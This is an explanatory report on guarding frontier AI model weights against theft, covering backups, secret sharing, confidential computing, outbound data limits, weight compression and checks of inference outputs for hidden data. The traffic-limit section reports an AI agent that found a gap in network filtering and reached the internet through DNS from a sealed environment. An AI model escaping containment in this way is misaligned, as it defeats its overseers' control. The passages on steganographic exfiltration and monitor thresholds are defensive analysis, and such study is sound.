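The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees and people who apply for security clearances. In June 2015 it disclosed two thefts of these records, which the Congressional Research Service summarized for Congress the following month in *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. One exposed the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former employees. The other exposed background investigation records and affected 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million who had never applied themselves and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners.

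Only some of the stolen secrets could be replaced. The thieves took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in their forms, which OPM could reset. They also took Social Security numbers and fingerprints. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government can reissue Social Security numbers but not fingerprints. The first estimate was that the thieves had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people. OPM (2015) raised this to about 5.6 million in September, after it found archived records it had not previously analyzed.

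By July 2015, officials believed that the intruders were no longer in OPM's systems, and OPM had taken its online application forms out of service to improve their security. OPM had made progress on recovery as the resiliency framework defines it, but someone else still had the stolen files. The House Oversight Committee's staff report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), found that the breach had been preventable. It also said of the background files, "Nor is there any way to remedy the problem", in a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016).

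OPM could only try to limit the consequences. It offered the victims and their minor children free protection against identity theft, and a group of government experts began to study how an adversary might misuse fingerprints. OPM said the opportunities for misuse were limited at the time but might grow as technology changed. The harm from an irreplaceable secret can therefore increase years after the theft. For example, Schneier said the stolen database would be very profitable to criminals if cash machines that accept fingerprints became common in twenty years.

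Some remedies make a stolen secret less useful to the thief. The House Oversight Committee recommended that federal agencies use Social Security numbers less, and Schneier wanted people to stop treating the numbers as secrets. If no bank or agency accepts a number as proof of identity, a thief gains little from having it. The owner of a login system can likewise stop accepting fingerprints, but the prints would still identify people. The Congressional Research Service warned that stolen prints might reveal the true identities of undercover officials, and no change to a login system would prevent that. Changing the owner's systems would not stop a thief from using stolen weights either.

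Schneier also described systems that never hold the irreplaceable secret in one place. Apple stored fingerprint data only on each user's phone. Many other systems store only the output of a mathematical function, which can be used to check a finger but not to reconstruct the print. OPM, by contrast, had stored the actual fingerprints of millions of people. An AI company cannot store only such an output, because it needs the weights themselves to run the model, but it decides when to create them.

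### Rotate, prevent or postpone

For revocable secrets, the main task is to plan rotation, which means replacing each secret regularly and being able to replace it immediately in an emergency. The plan needs a list of every system that accepts the secret, an alert when a replacement is overdue, and an automatic procedure that staff have practiced. Without such a procedure, a company that fears an outage will put off the replacement, as Microsoft did. For renewable secrets, the owner has to renew them often enough that a thief wouldn't have time to collect as many as they need.

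The owner of an irreplaceable secret can reduce two quantities in the formula e^(−λt). Preventive security reduces λ, the rate of successful theft. The owner can also reduce t, the time during which the secret exists to be stolen, by destroying it earlier or creating it later, for example by delaying a model's training.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently postponed creating a set of weights partly for this reason. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), Amodei says the delay was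 primarily to give the company time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. He adds that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. The essay is a sequel to one from September in which he called for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

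How much such a delay reduces the risk of theft depends on what the company does with the time. At the same illustrative rate of 10% a year, the risk is 18% if the company has to guard the model for two years from the start of training. A six-week delay alone leaves the risk at 18%, because the two years begin later. If the company uses the six weeks to halve the rate, the risk falls to 9.5%.

But the company could have done the same security work during the first six weeks of training. The weights would then have faced the old rate of risk for those six weeks and the new rate for the rest of the two years, for a total risk of 10.0%. Compared with that, delaying training lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, and probably by less, since a model in its first weeks of training has learned little worth stealing.

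The comparison assumes that engineers can improve security as well during a training run as during a pause. That may be wrong if they have to rebuild the training cluster, or if the run's deadlines keep delaying the work. If the improvement would not happen at all without the pause, the whole fall from 18% to 9.5% is due to the pause. Either way, six weeks is short compared with the roughly five years that RAND estimated in 2024 it would take to protect against the most capable attackers. Six weeks can be enough to finish security work that is well advanced, but it is hardly enough for a whole program.

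An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has given anything up by waiting. Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that such a public statement would make a sham risky, because an insider would probably expose it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure for the delay's effect, but it measures the effect on when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, given that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the group thinks this slightly too low. The security case for waiting is about who will have a copy of one particular model,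 and a delay could greatly reduce the chance of theft even if it barely changed when such capabilities arrive.

Postponement sets a company back against its competitors in a way that ordinary security work may not. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival trains a similar model with weaker defenses in the meantime, a thief can steal that model instead, and the first company's restraint won't have made the public safer.

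A rule that bound every developer would remove much of this difficulty. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to assess their risks, including security risks, each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei, supports this requirement. The start of training is the right time to assess the security of weights, because if a company waits until just before release, the weights may already have been exposed to theft for months.

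## Choose how many copies to keep and where they can be read

A developer that cannot replace its weights after a theft can make a theft less likely by keeping fewer copies of them. Ordinary backup practice recommends the opposite, and so does part of the resiliency framework. Ross and colleagues define the technique Redundancy as providing "multiple protected instances of critical resources". They divide it into three approaches:

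- Protected Backup and Restore: Back up information and software, and defend both the backups and the process of restoring them.
- Surplus Capacity: Keep spare storage, processing power or communications.
- Replication: Keep synchronized duplicates in several locations.

They also warn that careless redundancy duplicates vulnerabilities and enlarges the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can try to get in. For weights, even careful redundancy enlarges the attack surface.

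### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a company keeps n full, readable copies of a model. Over some period, each copy has a probability p of being lost and the same probability of being stolen, independently of the others. The company loses the model only if it loses every copy, which has a probability of pⁿ. A thief needs only one copy, and the probability that at least one is stolen is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative p of 2%.

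| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 8 in a million | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 18.3% |

A second copy removes nearly all the risk of loss. The fourth and fifth copies reduce an already negligible risk, but together they add almost four percentage points to the risk of theft. Loss also does less harm than theft, because the company can train the model again.

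Surplus Capacity largely avoids the conflict. A spare server with no weights on it helps keep the service running and holds nothing for a thief to copy until the company loads the model.

### Encrypted backups and the custody of keys

Most backups do not have to be readable. If the company encrypts all five copies and keeps the key somewhere else, a thief needs both a copy and the key. If the key also has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can read the weights falls from 9.6% to 9.6% × 2%, or about 0.19%. In NIST's framework, Ross and colleagues also call for backups that protect confidentiality as well as integrity and authenticity.

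All five backups are useless without the 32-byte key, so keeping only one copy of it raises the chance of losing the model from 3 in a billion to about 2%. Keeping three copies of the key reduces that to about 8 in a million, but the chance of theft goes back up to 0.57%. The company still has to weigh loss against theft when it decides how many copies of the key to keep.

A small secret is easier to guard in some ways, because the company can lock it in a vault or a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. But a thief can also memorize it, photograph it, or send it out in a single network packet.

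If another company, such as a cloud provider, stores the backups, the owner should hold the encryption keys so that the provider's staff cannot decrypt the backups. SA-9(6), an optional safeguard in NIST's general catalogue, requires the owner to have exclusive control of the keys. The owner can encrypt the data before sending it, or use a component at the provider's site that only the owner can operate.

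Restoring a backup brings the encrypted file and its key together, so an attacker who cannot read the backups might cause an outage to make the company decrypt one. Ross and colleagues note that such transitions are often periods of exposure, and they suggest closer monitoring during them.

### Splitting the key into shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) how to store a secret so that a single theft doesn't expose it and a single loss doesn't destroy it. His method splits the secret into n shares, any k of which are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

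The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. To require three shares, the owner chooses a curve f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are random. The shares are the curve's values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Anyone with three shares can work out the curve and find s, its value at x = 0. Every possible value of s fits any two shares equally well.

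All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With the prime 17, the secret 7 and the curve 7 + 3x + 5x², the first three shares are 15, 16 and 10. For these three positions, the secret is 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. Real systems use far larger primes.

The choice of k sets the balance between theft and loss. A thief has to steal k shares, while the owner loses the secret only after losing n − k + 1 of them. With five shares and a 2% risk for each, the results are:

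| Shares needed | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as five full copies) | 9.6% | 3 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.38% | 8 in 10 million |
| 3 | 8 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 8 in 10 million | 0.38% |
| 5 | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |

Requiring three shares makes theft more than a thousand times less likely than with five full copies, and the risk of loss is still tiny.

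Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a 1-terabyte model into five shares would take 5 terabytes. It is cheaper to encrypt the model, keep several encrypted backups and split only the key into shares. With five backups and a key that takes three of five shares to rebuild, a thief must obtain a backup as well as three shares, and the chance of that is about 7 in a million.

### Cutting the file into fragments

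In the 1980s, researchers on intrusion tolerance, the study of systems that stay secure after part of them has been broken into, developed a related idea called fragmentation, redundancy and scattering. The system cuts a file into fragments that mean little in isolation, makes several copies of each, and scatters them so that no single site has enough to rebuild the file. Joni Fraga and David Powell described a file system of this kind in 1985, and *Intrusion Tolerance in Distributed Computing Systems* (1991), by Yves Deswarte, Laurent Blain and Jean-Charles Fabre, extended the approach.

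The NIST framework also includes fragmentation, as an approach to Dynamic Positioning, the technique of distributing resources and moving them around. NIST's reason for the corresponding safeguard, SI-23, applies directly to model weights. Once an adversary has exfiltrated information, there is "generally no way for the organization to recover the lost information". Dividing the information among several systems makes the adversary work harder, which increases the chance of detection. NIST adds that fragmentation also slows the owner's own access, and that the owner should decide how far to take it based on the value of the information and current threat intelligence.

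SI-23 allows fragments that reveal information on their own, and an unencrypted slice of a weights file exposes all the weights in it. RAND warned that even a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". Developers should therefore encrypt a model before fragmenting it. Fragmenting a model without keeping spare copies also makes losing it more likely, since the owner needs every fragment.

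### Renewing the shares

A patient intruder could steal one share this year and another the next. If each share has a 2% risk of theft per year, the intruder has about a 4.6% chance of collecting three of the five within ten years.

Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung proposed a remedy in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). The holders periodically replace their shares without changing the secret or assembling it in one place. They do this by adding a random curve whose value at zero is zero. In the example above, adding the curve 4x + 2x² changes the first three shares from 15, 16 and 10 to 4, 15 and 6. The new shares still give 7, since 12 − 45 + 6 = −27, which is 7 modulo 17. But a thief who combines the old shares 1 and 2 with the new share 3 gets 45 − 48 + 6 = 3 instead of 7.

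In the full protocol, every holder contributes part of the random curve, so no single holder knows all of it, and the holders can detect false contributions. They then erase the old shares. A thief now has to steal three shares between one renewal and the next. With yearly renewal, the ten-year risk falls from 4.6% to about 0.08%.

Renewing the shares lets a defender recover secrecy after a partial theft, which is rarely possible. If an intruder has taken two shares, renewal makes both useless, provided the intruder no longer has access to the machines that hold the new ones. Renewal does not help if the intruder has taken three shares, because they already have the key.

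### When one failure exposes everything

These figures assume that the thefts are independent, but in most companies they are not. The five sites may be in different countries and still rely on the same administrator or login system. The signing key stolen from Microsoft in the Storm-0558 case was a failure of this kind, since it could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker gains control of an account that can read and delete everything at all five sites. The table adds this to the earlier risks.

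| | Independent risks only | With a 1% common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, five full copies | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Theft, three of five shares needed | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| Loss, five full copies | 3 in a billion | 1.0% |

The common failure hardly changes the risk of theft for full copies, which was already high. For the shared key, it makes theft about 130 times more likely, and adding more shares would not help. A company that splits a key among five servers run by the same team gets much less protection than the formula implies. The holders should have separate administrators and login systems, and at least some of the shares could be kept offline.

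The same reasoning applies to Diversity, which means using different designs or suppliers so that one flaw does not disable everything. Diversity helps protect shares, because a thief has to defeat several different systems, but it makes a full copy easier to steal, because only one of those systems has to be weak. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that Redundancy and Diversity together resist attacks but increase the attack surface. If five full copies were behind the same controls, so that a thief could steal either all of them or none, the chance of a theft would be 2%, compared with 9.6% if they failed independently.

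### Moving copies around

Dynamic Positioning is meant to make assets harder to find and to speed up recovery. Some versions, such as moving intrusion sensors, don't affect secrecy. Moving the weights is riskier, because every move creates a second copy, sends it over a network or on a physical drive, and relies on someone to destroy the first. If each move carried a 0.1% risk of theft, weekly moves would add up to a risk of about 5% a year.

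The benefit of moving the weights around is also doubtful, because an intruder can probably find a terabyte file that many machines have to load, wherever the company puts it. Ross and colleagues say that Dynamic Positioning makes it harder for an organization to keep track of its own security. Regular transfers of whole models would also make a theft look more like normal traffic. When a company has to move weights, it should encrypt them and send the key separately, after checking the destination.

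### Copies in use

Encryption and sharing protect a model in storage, but the model has to be readable where it runs, which is where most of the copies are. An Nvidia B200, a specialized chip that runs large models, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A 1-terabyte model needs at least six of these chips, and in practice might take up a whole server of eight. A company running that model on 8,000 chips would then have 1,000 copies in use, probably in several data centers.

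If each of the 1,000 servers had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.5%, about the same as for the five unprotected backups. Each chip holds only part of the model, but this gives little protection when the same administrators control all eight chips. Splitting a backup key into shares does not protect the copies on these servers.

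### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software the TEE has loaded. The owner of the weights can check the attestation before releasing the decryption key.

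According to RAND, confidential computing for accelerators was not yet ready for production in 2024. It has since become a commercial service. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's support for confidential virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on the newer B200, the protection covers the weights in the main processor's memory, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between them.

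Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on one eight-chip server with the protection on and off. They measured how much throughput, the amount of work done per second, it cost:

| Workload on B200 chips | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One chip, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
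| Running models on standard, unadjusted software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The protection hardly slows the calculations. The slowdown comes from encrypted communication, including the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the commands into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. Protection slows training more because the chips constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

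*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found a 4–8% loss of speed on the older H100, which shrank as the workload grew. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave a running model unprotected, at least on a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle.

They also did not test whether the protection works, and there is reason to doubt that it is complete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines Nvidia's B300, on which several customers can share the network that connects the chips. Attestation lets a customer verify the state of the processor and the accelerators, but it does not yet cover the software that manages the shared network or the tables that direct its traffic.

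A more serious problem became public in October 2025, when researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the TEEs of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection by letting an attacker run AI workloads without a TEE. An owner who relied on attestation could then send a decryption key to an unprotected machine.

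SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's Xeon 6 processors, the family used in Asad and Grunseid's server, among the affected products. The attack requires physical access, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, pointed out that such systems are supposed to withstand exactly this threat.

How much the attack matters depends on who controls the building. In a developer's own well-guarded data center, confidential computing still stops a remote intruder, or an administrator without physical access to the machines, from reading the weights out of memory. If the developer does not trust the data center's operator, that operator has the physical access the attack needs, so the developer should not send readable weights there based on an attestation alone.

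RAND set out three conditions for using a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect weights. The TEE must resist physical attack, which the TEEs in accelerators did not do in 2024. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and never leave it. And the TEE must run only approved, audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. The last condition matters because a TEE protects whatever program runs inside it, so it will not stop someone from downloading the weights through a flaw in that program.

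To protect against the most capable attackers, RAND wanted developers to go further and run production models only in devices similar to HSMs. These devices would store the weights permanently, allow only inference and limited further training, and have no function for exporting the weights. The company could then run many copies that no one could read. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

### Fewer copies and stricter rules for making them

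Until such devices exist, a developer has to limit the number of readable copies. One of RAND's urgent recommendations is to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND explained that a thief can bypass an otherwise comprehensive defense if there is a less secure copy elsewhere.

RAND's stricter rules allow separate copies for training, research and production, but researchers may not make more on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, have to approve each new full copy, and the company records it. No more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. RAND acknowledges that these restrictions would disrupt existing work, since popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights. Its experts also disagreed about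 how many people should have any access to weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

There is little public evidence of what AI companies do. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given that May, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centers. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working on protection against the most capable states. This was her own assessment, and she said that companies do not publicly state how secure they are. Practice may have changed since then.

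Even RAND's less demanding rules forbid copies on laptops and require a company either to block unapproved copies or to regularly search its network for them.

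## Limit outbound data and decide when to stop the service

An intruder who reaches a server where the weights are readable can start copying them at once. The weights stay confidential only if the company interrupts the transfer before the copy is complete. A later alarm may help investigators but doesn't protect the weights.

NIST's framework has a technique for each part of this task. Analytic Monitoring means continually watching and analyzing what happens on a system, and Adaptive Response means changing the system quickly to manage a risk. Ross and colleagues divide Adaptive Response into three approaches. They define two of them, Dynamic Reconfiguration and Dynamic Resource Allocation, as changes that keep the service or its critical functions running. A defender of model weights may have to cut customers off, and only the third approach, Adaptive Management, clearly allows that. It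 covers changes in how an organization uses its defenses.

### How much leaks before someone stops it

The amount a thief can take over a network depends on four quantities:

**fraction leaked = outbound rate × (time to detect + time to halt) ÷ size of the weights**

The outbound rate is the fastest the thief can send data. The time to detect runs from the start of the copying to the alarm, and the time to halt runs from the alarm until data stops flowing. A result of 1 or more means the thief has all the weights.

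An incident at OpenAI gives realistic values for both times, although it did not involve stolen weights. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a sealed research environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. But the planned automatic stop did not run, according to *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026). The team was unsure whether to pause, and someone shut the job down by hand only after two and a half hours. The table applies these delays to the theft of a 1-terabyte model.

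| Outbound rate | Time for a full copy | Leaked after 15 minutes | Leaked after 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Everything | Everything |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.01% | 0.1% |

An outbound limit gives the monitoring staff time to act. At 10 gigabits per second, even the 15-minute alarm comes too late. At 100 megabits per second, the slow halt lets the attacker take ten times as much of the model as a prompt one would have.

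An engineer can also work backwards from the largest acceptable leak:

**highest outbound rate = acceptable fraction × size of the weights ÷ (time to detect + time to halt)**

Suppose the company wants to lose less than 10% of a 1-terabyte model and needs 10 days to detect and stop a theft. It must limit outbound data to less than about 0.93 megabits per second. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold before sending them, the limit falls to about 0.06 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

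### How long intruders stay unnoticed

Ten days is a little optimistic. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report from Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. It is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

Dwell time starts when the intruder enters, but the formula measures time from the start of copying. An intruder who needs a week to find the weights has less time to send them, so using dwell time is cautious in that respect. In other respects, the median is too low to be cautious. Half of the intruders in Mandiant's cases stayed longer, and if the chance of detection were the same every day, 5% would still be undetected after 60 days. The median also excludes intrusions that nobody discovers.

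The median also mixes different kinds of attackers. Mandiant contrasts criminals who want an immediate impact with espionage groups and insiders who try to stay hidden as long as possible. Someone stealing weights would probably behave like the espionage groups. Mandiant links the rise in the median to intruders who stay longer, often by hiding in edge devices. These devices, such as routers and gateways at a network's boundary, usually produce few security records. An AI-generated summary of the report on the site Endigest gives an average of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

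The table shows the highest rate that keeps the leak below 10% of a 1-terabyte model.

| Time to detect and halt | Limit for uncompressed weights | Limit if the thief shrinks them 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 222 megabits per second | 14 megabits per second |
| 1 day | 9.3 | 0.58 |
| 10 days | 0.93 | 0.058 |
| 14 days | 0.66 | 0.041 |
| 122 days | 0.076 | 0.005 |

When detection takes two weeks, cutting the time to halt the service from two and a half hours to a few seconds raises the permissible outbound data rate by less than 1%. A fast halt is worthwhile when the company expects to notice a theft within minutes or hours. For slow thefts, the company has to detect the theft sooner or send out less data.

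Mandiant's remark about edge devices also affects where to enforce the limit. If an intruder controls the gateway that counts outgoing data, the count cannot be trusted. The limit therefore needs its own device with separate administrators, along with a second count taken elsewhere.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small a stolen model could be. AI companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed versions to work immediately and at full speed, whereas a thief can accept one that needs repair. Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models much further than usual, rebuilt them, and gave them some extra training to recover the lost quality. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

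| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 (56.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 (70.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 (70.5) |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 (70.5) |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, which lowered the smaller model's score by only 1.6 points. The repair training used 1 billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

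The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about 11-fold compression. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They suggest that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed very close to the originals, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

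A defender should measure compression in bits per weight, because the compression ratio depends on the precision at which the company stored the model. At 1.15 bits per weight, a 1-terabyte model shrinks to 72 gigabytes if the company stored it at 16 bits per weight, but only to 144 gigabytes, a 7-fold reduction, if it was stored at 8 bits. A 16-fold reduction is a reasonable assumption for planning, but nobody has published a test of such compression on a frontier model.

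Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress by training its weights to resemble one another less. This raised the thief's cost by 3–10%, far less than halving a company's outbound data limit would.

### Whether part of a model is worth stealing

The 10% target is based on the assumption that a tenth of a model is of little use. Brown and colleagues similarly assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. This is probably right for a random tenth of the weights, because every answer depends on calculations throughout the network. RAND was less confident about larger portions, as its warning about a quarter of the weights shows. A thief can also choose which parts to take first.

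Compression makes the 10% target misleading when it is applied to the original file size. A thief who has sent out 100 gigabytes has taken 10% of a 1-terabyte file, but that is more than enough for a complete, slightly damaged copy of the model, which is only 62.5 gigabytes when compressed 16-fold. The 28-fold version of the smaller Qwen model took up less than 4% of the original size and still kept most of its advantage over guessing. The company should set the size in the formula to the smallest size at which the whole model is still useful and apply the 10% to that, as in the right-hand column of the table of limits.

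Small leaks can also add up. An intruder who takes 5% of the weights this spring and another 5% in the autumn has two pieces of the same model. Brown and colleagues examined a defense that regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could realign the pieces of a single layer with standard linear algebra and little computation, although rebuilding the whole model from realigned layers was much harder. A cautious company would keep a running total of possible leaks for as long as it uses the same weights.

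### How low the limit can go

An outbound limit works even against an attack nobody has foreseen. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no one can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

Anthropic has used such limits since at least 2025. Its report on ASL-3, a set of safeguards it introduced for its more capable models, lists controls on outbound bandwidth among the measures that protect weights against non-state thieves, along with requiring two people to authorize certain actions. Anthropic explained that its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It expected eventually to lower the limits enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. Introducing the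 limits also forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its detection of intruders generally.

Anthropic's aim is the right one, but to tell whether a company has reached it, an outsider would have to know the formula's values for the rate, the detection time and the smallest useful size of the model.

A company that sells text has to send it to its customers. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day. That is 3 terabytes a day, or an average of 278 megabits per second, which is about 420 times the limit of 0.66 megabits per second for a 14-day detection time. Text compresses well, but even tenfold compression inside the data center would leave the flow at about 40 times the limit.

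The company therefore has to reduce the part of the flow that a thief can use. A thief who can send data out only through the service receives only the answers sent to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could operate at most 0.2% of the accounts without attracting attention. If the company also checks that everything leaving is an ordinary answer, the thief has to hide the data inside readable text (steganography). Brown and colleagues estimate that at most a tenth of the text could carry hidden data. The table applies these figures to the 3-terabyte service. Its last row assumes an output check that limits the usable share to 0.5%.

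| What the thief can use | Data per day | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take 62.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outbound traffic | 3 terabytes | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Only answers to the thief's accounts | 6 gigabytes | 167 days | 10 days |
| Only data hidden in those answers (10%) | 0.6 gigabytes | 4.6 years | 104 days |
| Hidden data that also passes output checks (0.5%) | 0.03 gigabytes | 91 years | 5.7 years |

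These are rough estimates, because the 10% and the 0.5% come from studies that measured capacity differently. But each restriction makes the theft take at least 10 times as long, and none of them reduces what honest customers receive.

Images and speech weaken the defense considerably. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day for each user raises outbound traffic about 50-fold, and half an hour of speech about 1,000-fold. The 104 days in the table would fall to about two days with images, and to two and a half hours with speech as well. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send out only text. The company then has to limit traffic between those servers and the other machines as strictly as traffic to the internet.

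*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a more radical separation. The most capable model would answer questions in a strictly limited number of bits, and a weaker model outside the protected area would ask the questions and write the full text for the customer. If 10 bits per request were enough, a billion requests a day would send out 1.25 gigabytes, or 0.12 megabits per second. That would stay under the 14-day limit with no other checks, as long as the weights could not be compressed. The weaker model would be easier to steal, so the arrangement makes sense only if its theft would matter much less. Customers would also have to accept the weaker model's writing.

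Training does not have this difficulty, since no customers are waiting for the output. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing the company's strongest models. When OpenAI used those models to attack the environments' boundaries, the models found new paths to the internet. An outbound limit close to zero is feasible there, but it only works if it covers every route out. The agent in the September incident got out through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, which many networks leave open by default.

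### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

A limit on volume cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that carries part of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that can. A language model generates text one token at a time, selecting each partly at random using a number called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed produces almost exactly the same tokens. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to produce different ones.

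In their design, the company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of the answers and compares the tokens with the logged ones. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of generating them in sequence.

The comparison is not exact because rounding errors differ slightly between runs. In about 2% of positions, more than one token was plausible, and a thief can hide data there. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity without detection, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. They report a false positive rate of 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for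 a service that produces billions of tokens.

The paper's example is a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about 1 terabyte a day, where the check lengthens a theft from one day to more than 200. The paper gives the traffic as 1,000 gigabits, but its times are correct only if the unit is gigabytes. The example also ignores compression. If compression leaves the thief only 62.5 gigabytes to send, 200 days become 12.5, slightly less than Mandiant's median dwell time. Output checks therefore work best together with limits on volume.

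Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token. An alarm set to go off at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous was triggered by almost every stream of 250 honest answers, yet it failed to detect any attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

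They replaced it with a running score. After each answer, the score rises if mismatches are more frequent or more surprising than in honest traffic, and otherwise stays level or falls. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance of any false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to stay below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the traffic and machines still resemble those used for calibration. A new model, different hardware or an unusual mix of prompts would require recalibration.

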